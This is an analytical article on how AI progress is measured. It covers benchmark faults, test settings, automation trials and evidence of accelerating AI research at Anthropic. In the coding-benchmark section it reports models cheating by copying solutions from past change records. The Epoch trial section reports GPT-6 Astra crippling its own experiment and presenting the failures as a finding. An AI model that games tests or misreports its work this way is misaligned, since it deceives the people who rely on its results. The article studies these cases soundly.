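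In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real research tasks are far messier than benchmark tasks, and that models can complete only much shorter ones. The argument draws on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

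Internal data are valuable because they describe work that someone needed done. But four months is a short period, and staff may give models harder jobs as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. Naam also compares real work with extrapolations, so part of the gap could come from extending METR's trend too far. The data are strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of project a company can hand over to a model, but weaker evidence that ability on well-defined tasks has stopped growing at METR's rate.

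Kwa also rejects that reading of the horizon, because a model with an eight-hour horizon fails half of the eight-hour tasks, and someone has to find the failures. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because longer tasks can fail in more complicated ways. How much AI speeds up research is a separate question, and answering it requires records of how people spend their time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question for one company. The budget matters too, and METR's *Notes* include Cunningham's survey of measures that account for an agent's spending.

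Critics have also asked why METR used so few tasks. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, Kwa, who co-wrote the METR paper, explained that good tasks are expensive to make, so the team made roughly the smallest number that would give acceptable error bars. That was reasonable for measuring a trend over six years, but it leaves too little data to rank models released a few months apart. Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous record.

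### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models and the abilities that matter for AI research. Its full title includes the claim that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

The update addresses two of the criticisms. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the results: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

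A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase a year. This doubling time, about 110 days, falls between METR's January figures of 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. Both articles compare it with an earlier doubling time of about four months, which is close to the January figure for the trend since 2023. METR's original 2025 estimate was seven months, so the comparison with four months understates how much METR's estimates have changed.

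It would also be a mistake to draw a trend from the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 scored in March to Astra's working week, because the two figures come from different suites. The previous change of suite moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%, though the model had not changed. The new tasks also worsen the problem of human times. Newsroom America describes them as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the old ones, and timing several skilled people for a week each would be very expensive.

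The models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to tasks with a checkable result, and METR has not published a comparable growth rate for tasks that require judgement.

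## How do faulty tests and test settings change a trend?

A trend in scores measures progress only if a given score means the same thing at each date. Faulty questions can change what it means, and each kind of fault bends the trend differently. Suppose six fictional models come out at equal intervals, each better than the last by one unit on the logit scale. The table shows their scores on a sound test and on three variants:

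| Model | Sound test | 20% of questions broken | 30% of questions leaked to models 4 to 6 | Much harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 27% | 22% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 73% | 58% | 81% | 5% |
| 5 | 88% | 70% | 92% | 12% |
| 6 | 95% | 76% | 97% | 27% |

If the grader rejects every answer to a broken question, no model can score above 80%. The first model loses about two points and the sixth loses 19, so progress seems to stall with a quarter of the test unsolved. Converting the scores to logits doesn't fix this, because the gap between the fifth and sixth models is then 0.3 instead of 1.

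The leak raises the gain between the third and fourth models from 23 points to 31. Later steps are nearly the right size on the logit scale, so a leak of constant size looks like one burst of progress. The trend stays too steep only if each new model has seen more of the questions than the one before.

On the much harder test, the first three models improve as fast as the others, but each would answer fewer than one of 50 questions correctly on average, so their progress doesn't show up in the scores, which later climb suddenly.

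Epoch AI's tests of models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game with several difficulty levels, are a real example of the last effect. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. At the hardest level, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. A chart of the hardest level alone would show little progress before those two models.

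The game is nearly ten years old, so models may have learned its tactics from their training data. To check this, the researchers also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest level, but that level is easier than the original's: top human players win an estimated 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original. Astra's odds of winning were 2.6 times as high in the sequel as in the original, and the human players' odds were 3.4 times as high, so prior knowledge could have given Astra only a modest advantage.

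### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a coding test of 500 tasks, each based on a problem that programmers have already fixed in an open-source Python project. A model gets the problem description and the code as it was before the fix, and its changes must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) starts from an apparent slowdown: the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

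OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

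OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model found difficult, and faulty tasks are more likely to be among them, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the tasks that o3 solved, and some of their tests may be lenient enough to accept a wrong answer.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. On the remaining tasks, the best models' failure rate would then have dropped from about 10% to 3% in the six months, which is fast progress.

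However, models passed some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a later version of the software in which the required feature had appeared. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month gain. The rise could therefore reflect better programming, better recall of published fixes, or both. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many of the faulty tasks earlier models passed.

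OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. This is good evidence that tasks leaked into the training data at all three companies, but it doesn't show how much the leaks raised any model's score.

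OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all the public tasks). Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

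If every broken task were unsolvable, the best possible score would be 73% by the agents' count of broken tasks and 66% by the engineers', both below the 80.3% that a model had already achieved. The model could exceed these limits partly because some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. But even if models passed all of those tasks, the limit would rise only to 77% by the agents' count or 75% by the engineers'. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks that reviewers considered broken in other ways.

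A model that passed a test with missing requirements could have guessed them from the surrounding code, or it could have had access to the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. METR had a similar problem with models cheating on its tasks.

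*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports a lower figure from a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That would put the maximum score between 76% and 85%, which is compatible with the best score. Only one person did the audit, but it didn't depend on a filter to choose the tasks, and "unsolvable" is more useful than "broken" for working out the maximum score.

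### Correcting a mathematics test

Epoch AI corrected its own test, FrontierMath, in June 2026. The revision, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, is a share of only the tasks that models failed.

An error doesn't always make a problem unsolvable. If all of these errors had done so, a perfect model would have scored 58% before the correction, and a model that could solve one problem in ten would have scored about 6% instead of 10%. The correction therefore matters much more for recent models than for early ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the test. If a chart placed this score after results from the uncorrected version, some of the correction's effect would look like progress, just as a change of index version can create a false fall.

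### One model with two scores

A model takes a test inside a harness, software that passes it the questions, gives it tools, and sets limits on its work. In long tasks, the harness also has to manage the context, the text that the model can see at any moment. If the model's notes drop out of the context halfway through a puzzle, it may fail a puzzle it could have solved with them.

Test settings can greatly change scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning in game-like environments. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a neutral harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own adapter for managing context. The previous best was 30.2%, by Claude Opus 5.

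| Comparison with Claude Opus 5 | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Astra on the neutral harness | 32.5 | 1.4 |
| Astra with OpenAI's adapter | 69.7 | 7.7 |

The neutral harness is the right basis for a trend because it keeps the software the same while the models change. OpenAI's launch page gives prominence to the 99.9% that Astra scored with OpenAI's own tools. That score is more relevant to customers who will use those tools anyway, and it shows that Astra could do much of what it failed to do on the neutral harness. But the difference between that score and Opus 5's 30.2% combines the effects of a new model and new software. Testing Opus 5 with context management designed for it would show how much of the gain came from the model.

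If a neutral harness suits one company's models better than another's, a change in which company leads may look like a change in the rate of progress. eWeek reports that OpenAI's figures put Astra almost seven points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on a coding test called DeepSWE, while Artificial Analysis's own coding index puts Fable 0.2 points ahead. The tests differ as well as the harnesses, so not all of the difference between these results comes from the settings.

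### Effort, spending and refusals

Testers also choose how long a model can reason and how much it can spend. A spending limit can make a price cut look like a gain in ability. Suppose a tester allows $2 per task, and a model solves 50 of 100 tasks within the limit and could solve ten more for $2 to $4 each. If the provider halves its token price, the unchanged model scores 60%. A token limit would avoid this but penalize models that use many cheap tokens. With no limit, the trend reflects higher spending per task as well as better models.

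Such settings can change during a series, as in the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of projects on which human judges found an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. That share was 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out and later 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

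The newer agents also had better software. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a setup with up to 24 hours of computing time per project and a second agent that criticised the work so that the first could revise it. The sixfold rise in eight months therefore can't be credited to the models alone. It is safer to compare Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3% in the same round.

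Safety filters can lower a score in the same way. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. Anthropic's filters screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models, then either refused the ones they flagged or passed them to Opus 4.8. Suppose a model would score 80% on a test, and the filters flag a tenth of the questions, which are about as hard for it as the rest. Its score would fall to 72% if the filters refused those questions, or to 78% if a weaker model answered them and got 60% right. These lower scores describe the product that customers can buy rather than the model's own ability.

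### Who reports the scores

Many published scores come from the companies that built the models, and these companies can choose the harness, the effort setting and which tests to report. For example, Anthropic published a score of 81.2% for Fable 5.1 on SWE-bench Pro, while eWeek found no score from OpenAI for Astra on the same test.

Developers supplied 26% of the scores in Zhu's data. Their share was 40% on the ten anchor benchmarks, which link old models to new ones, and 19% on the rest. Developers' choices therefore have the most influence on the scores that determine how far apart the scale places different generations of models.

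Inflated scores wouldn't affect a trend if developers had always inflated them by the same amount on the logit scale. But the trend would be too steep if developers have put more effort into their test setups over time, as at least one seems to have done, judging by the ARC-AGI-3 adapter. Zhu notes that the source of a score and the age of the benchmark vary together, so their effects are hard to separate. The slower price decline that Zhu found after removing suspect anchors could therefore reflect generous reporting as well as leaked questions.

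Independent testers can make scores comparable by running every model themselves with the same setup, though this doesn't fix faulty tasks. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes using this approach.

### Can the leading models do Epoch AI's work?

Even a sound test with fixed settings measures only what its grader checks, so code can pass every automatic test and still be unfit to use. In METR's *Research update* (2025), reviewers took one random attempt per task and judged whether a project could accept the code without substantial extra work. They looked for missing functions, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other quality problems.

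Epoch AI also applied this kind of judgement to its own staff's jobs. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments. Mantell and Stewart report that each model received about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

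*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) judged the models' results by the criteria that would apply to an employee, and only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. Graders marked the results by hand, according to Epoch AI's page on the researcher who led the work, *Kelly Hong*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages, both 65%.

That doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the work, partly because they may have met the easier criteria. In one experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, although it had many examples of Epoch's style. An employee would have had to redo either piece of work.

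Requiring a model to meet every criterion can also hide progress, as a very hard test can. Suppose a task has ten criteria and the model's chance of meeting each is independent of the others. If that chance is 65%, about 1% of its attempts would pass. At 90% per criterion, 35% would pass, and at 99%, 90% would. Real criteria aren't independent, but the example shows why steady improvement might barely change a pass rate for a long time.

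The second round, published on 17 November, tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and Astra led the ECI. The results are compatible because the ECI compares models with one another and doesn't define how good a model must be to do a job.

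A similar test from outside Epoch gives the finding some support. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes giving agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers and thousands of dollars to spend on model use. The agents fell short there too, as the title indicates.

Epoch's result is good evidence that the best benchmark scores in late 2026 did not guarantee acceptable unsupervised work at a research organisation. It can't show what share of jobs AI could do, because most of Epoch's tasks involve research, data or charts. By comparison, *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations with at least 30 tasks in each. Epoch's margin of error is also wide because it used only 11 tasks. A model that could do 20% of such work acceptably would still have about a 9% chance of failing all 11.

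The test also doesn't measure how much time a model saves when a person checks and corrects its work, which is how many people use AI. Two rounds about six weeks apart can't provide a growth rate either. A longer series would need a fixed set of tasks, but Hong and colleagues have already dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the scores could stay low while AI takes over more of Epoch's work.

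## Has progress sped up?

Progress has accelerated if a measure of ability now rises faster than it used to. A run of new records doesn't establish this, because steady progress produces records too. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles every four months gains more minutes each year, but its logarithm rises at a constant rate, so researchers look for acceleration in the logarithm.

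### Lines, bends and curves

Suppose the best score on a capability index, measured every six months, is 120, 123, 126, 133 and 140. An analyst could fit these scores with one straight line, with two lines that meet at the third score, or with a quadratic curve that keeps getting steeper.

| Fit to the five scores | Largest miss | Prediction six months later | Prediction 18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
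| One line | 2.4 | 143 | 153 |
| Two joined lines | 0 | 147 | 161 |
| Quadratic curve | 0.7 | 149 | 173 |

The bent line and the curve follow the known scores more closely, but an extra bend or term can always fit some of the noise. A better test is to predict scores that the analyst held back. A next score of 147 would favor the bent line, while 150 would favor the curve. One good prediction could be luck, so researchers fit each candidate to the early data, measure its errors on later data, add one more observation and repeat. This is called expanding-window cross-validation.

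An analyst who looks at the finished chart and puts the bend where the slope changes most will find acceleration too often. If progress were steady, an analyst who ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at ten independent dates would find at least one break about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but the bias remains. Choosing the date using only the early data, or for a reason unrelated to the scores, helps.

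### One speed-up in the ECI, or two?

In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 8. Epoch AI later grouped the models by type and found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the best non-reasoning models. Both results describe the same acceleration in 2024.

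Reasoning may not be the whole cause of the speedup. In Epoch's table, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose 10 points in less than eleven months, or about 11 points a year, and some of that gain came before the first reasoning model. The average of 6 points a year covers both periods.

The year looks flat partly because the series starts with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 16 points above LLaMA-65B, the best earlier model in the table, which came out less than three weeks before it. Starting at such a high point lowers the early slope and makes the later speed-up look larger. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130.

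Whether the frontier sped up again in 2025 depends on the break date. The next table uses the first and last models in Epoch's reasoning series, o1-mini (September 2024) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 1.4 |

GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points more than GPT-5. Moving the break two months later therefore shifts a period of almost no progress from after the break to before it, which produces a 40% acceleration.

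According to Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a dashboard that uses Epoch's data, Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record score of 174 in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5's fixed score of 150 after about 15 months, or roughly 19 points a year. The climb from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fixed score of 130 to GPT-5's took under 14 months, or about 18 points a year. By these scores, the pace has hardly changed since mid-2024, but the latest score comes from a single new model and doesn't settle whether progress has sped up.

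### Three measures that bent and one that didn't

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration more formally by cross-validating eight candidate trends on four measures. The candidates ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

| Measure | Source of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Accelerated |
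| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | Tasks of different lengths | Accelerated |
| Combined mathematics index | Answers to individual questions from several mathematics tests | Accelerated |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks that require code | Steady |

The researchers compared the candidate curves mainly by their prediction errors over a preselected period, the six months after each cut-off. Across the three measures that accelerated, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On any single measure, however, several curves predicted about equally well. The study is therefore strong evidence that progress sped up, but it only weakly supports conclusions about the exact rate or whether the rate is still rising.

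Epoch AI also checked whether frequent releases were creating the effect, since a company that splits one improvement into three launches adds three points to a chart. The main conclusions held when the researchers used one value per day instead of one per release. Splitting the data by model type also avoids searching for the date that shows the most dramatic change. But by April 2026 it was widely known that reasoning models had done well, so the researchers chose this split with some knowledge of the results.

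The three positive results also overlap. The ECI draws on mathematics tests and now includes METR's time horizons, so one improvement can raise all three measures.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change in pace.

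Epoch's other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer. Developers have focused their training on these subjects for that reason. The study can't establish that progress has also sped up on work that is hard to grade.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of a later speed-up at one company, Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They examined internal benchmark scores, data on computing and staffing, and records of AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

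METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds the company's own benchmarks. According to Globaia's account of METR's chart, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR puts the later rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

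The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for scatter around one chosen pair of lines. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any speed-up. The interval is also too narrow if anyone chose October 2025 because the scores rose steeply afterwards.

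METR could include unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. These models raise the estimate. A technical report that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model gave a ratio of 1.7, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

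Unreleased models belong in a measurement of how fast a company develops AI, since a launch can come long after the work is done. But they should be dated the same way as released models. Suppose a chart dates public models by their launch and internal ones by the end of training, two months earlier. A 29-point gain that took 14 months would appear to take 12, which would raise the measured rate from 25 points a year to 29.

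Some of the internal scores on METR's chart may not be independent observations either. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and took them to be versions of the same underlying models.

The scores of Anthropic's public models in Epoch's September table also point to a speed-up, but its size depends on a single release:

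| Period | First and last model | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9 |
| September 2025 to 28 May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4 |
| September 2025 to 9 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Fable 5 | 22.4 |

The ratio is 1.3 if the later period ends with Opus 4.8 and 1.7 if it ends twelve days later with Fable 5. These figures use only end points and Epoch's index, so they don't replicate METR's fit, but they suggest why the result is sensitive to the choice of models.

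### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

When METR added other developers' models, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. It offers two readings of the gap.

Anthropic may have fallen behind its competitors in 2025. If so, its earlier pace is an unusually low baseline, some of its later gain was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth.

Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Suppose the best models' true ability rose by 25 points in the 19 months before October 2025 and by 32 points in the following year. The pace would have doubled, from 16 points a year to 32. Now suppose tuning had inflated the leading competitor's score by five points in October 2025, and an Anthropic model without such tuning led a year later. The measured gains would be 30 points and then 27, so the measured pace would have risen by a factor of only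 1.4, from 19 points a year to 27.

Claude 3 Opus held the record on Epoch's scores in February 2024, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored three points below GPT-5. The gap could be a real lag or the result of OpenAI's tuning. Testing the 2025 models on new private problems, which no developer could have trained for, would help distinguish between these explanations.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, develops the first reading further. It argues that the slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic's break could be the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would not require AI to have accelerated the research.

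This explanation fits the lack of a clear second break in the industry's frontier up to June 2026. But Anthropic had reasoning models well before October 2025, so the explanation holds only if the method's big gains came later than the method itself. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but disagrees about what has kept the pace up since.

A frontier that covers several companies can also speed up when none of them has. Suppose one company leads by ten points and gains 12 a year, while another gains 20. The frontier rises by 12 points a year until the second company takes the lead after 15 months, then by 20 a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found a similar effect in the leading companies' revenue. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025 as Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold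 a year, became a larger part of the total. This effect can explain an acceleration in a combined trend, but not one in Anthropic's own scores.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but calls the figure substantially uncertain. It argues partly by elimination, and is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also argues that extra hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

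Ruling out causes is a weak method here, because several modest ones could have followed one another. The direct evidence in the public report is also weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. If half the work of developing a model went 12 times as fast and the other half took as long as before, development overall would be only 1.8 times as fast.

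METR could not publish all of its evidence because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

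Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes would give competitors a roadmap. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but without it, readers can treat the 80% only as the opinion of informed outsiders. The ratio of 1.9 has firmer public support, although nobody outside can rerun the internal benchmarks behind it.

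### Anthropic's own answer

Before METR's report came out, Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

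The private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration overall.

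The exact factor matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the rule, which differs from METR's measurement in several ways:

| | METR's estimate | Anthropic's threshold, as applied in August |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | Anthropic's from March 2024 to October 2025 | The fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research |
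| What improves | Performance on well-specified tasks | Capabilities overall |
| Role of AI | A separate guess of about 80% | AI must be a plausible cause, rather than computing power or other inputs |
| Models | Up to October 2026, including unreleased ones | Those of mid-July 2026 |

By METR's central figures, AI alone has not doubled the pace of progress. If the speed-up is twofold and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone contributes a factor of 1.8. Taking 80% of the logarithm of the speed-up instead gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Anthropic's August statement and METR's November estimate are therefore compatible, especially as METR's data run three months longer.

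But the threshold as Cotra describes it requires only a twofold speed-up that AI has plausibly caused, even if AI doesn't account for the full factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said in the documents for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed it, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

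The estimated speed-up therefore depends heavily on the earlier pace. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI helped was 18 points a year instead of 15, a current pace of 29 would be a 1.6-fold speed-up. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis and where the company stands relative to the policy.

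### A jump or a continuing acceleration?

Even if the recent gains are real, they don't determine what happens next. Suppose a company's best model scores 150 after a long period in which scores rose by 16 points a year. Over the next year its scores reach 174. Three different stories fit that year:

| Months from the start | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | 154 | 158 | 170 | 174 | 182 | 190 |
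| The pace rises once, by half | 156 | 162 | 168 | 174 | 186 | 198 |
| The pace keeps rising | 154.5 | 160 | 166.5 | 174 | 192 | 214 |

The three paths stay within four points of each other during the first year. The 90% interval for the leading model in Epoch's September table was more than six points wide, so scores from a few models wouldn't be enough to tell the paths apart reliably. By the end of the second year, the paths are up to 24 points apart.

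The first story could describe a company that trains a much larger model. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model family above its Opus line, in spring 2026. thezvi writes that one could argue from public models alone for a step at Mythos and no other change in pace, but that the newer internal models rule that out. dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope, and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. That would be a smaller acceleration than METR's 1.9.

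Extrapolating from the jump gave a poor forecast. A forum article, *over eight months of progress in two*, converted the rise in ECI from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months. Starting from 12 hours, that would put Mythos Preview at 87 hours. The top of METR's later interval was only 55 hours. This doesn't refute the estimate, because METR's tests were unreliable at that length, but it doesn't support the idea that the pace of those two months continued.

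The third explanation is a feedback loop, in which each AI model speeds up work on the next. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put METR's estimate into its own model. Globaia reports that the group's six authors now expect an AI that matches the best human AI researchers in 2027. It also reports that their forecasting model projects four to five years' worth of progress that year if there is a feedback loop, compared with two if today's pace holds.

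Scores from several more models of the same size class would test for a one-time jump, because after a jump the slope should return to its old value. It takes longer to tell whether the pace rose once or keeps rising. In the example, those two paths are only six points apart after 18 months, and a single lucky release could close that gap.

The scores should all come from a single fit. It would also help to know how much computation went into each model and when Anthropic's researchers began using it. If AI assistance drives the pace, improvements should follow wider use of a new model after some delay, even when training computation grows no faster than before. Companies that use AI less in their research should also speed up less. Nobody can check either prediction from public data, because companies keep the dates of internal use and the computation figures secret.

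## How should a reader compare sources that disagree?

Two published rates can differ because one is wrong or because they measure different things. A reader can usually tell which by checking seven points in order:

1. The quantity. It may be the price of a token, the cost of a whole test or a finished task, the average price that buyers paid, or a measure of ability.
2. What the tracker holds constant. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of reaching a given score falls five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the leading models rises 3-fold to 18-fold. Both come from the same data, but only the falling cost is for a fixed score.
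3. The period, and whether a few months stand in for a full year.
4. The models in the sample.
5. The weights. An index may count models equally, by tokens or by spending, while a record of the lowest price gives all the weight to one model.
6. The unit. Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives the rate for sequencing as 1.84-fold a year, and 13 is seven times 1.84. The "four times" compares log rates: ln 13 is about four times ln 1.84.
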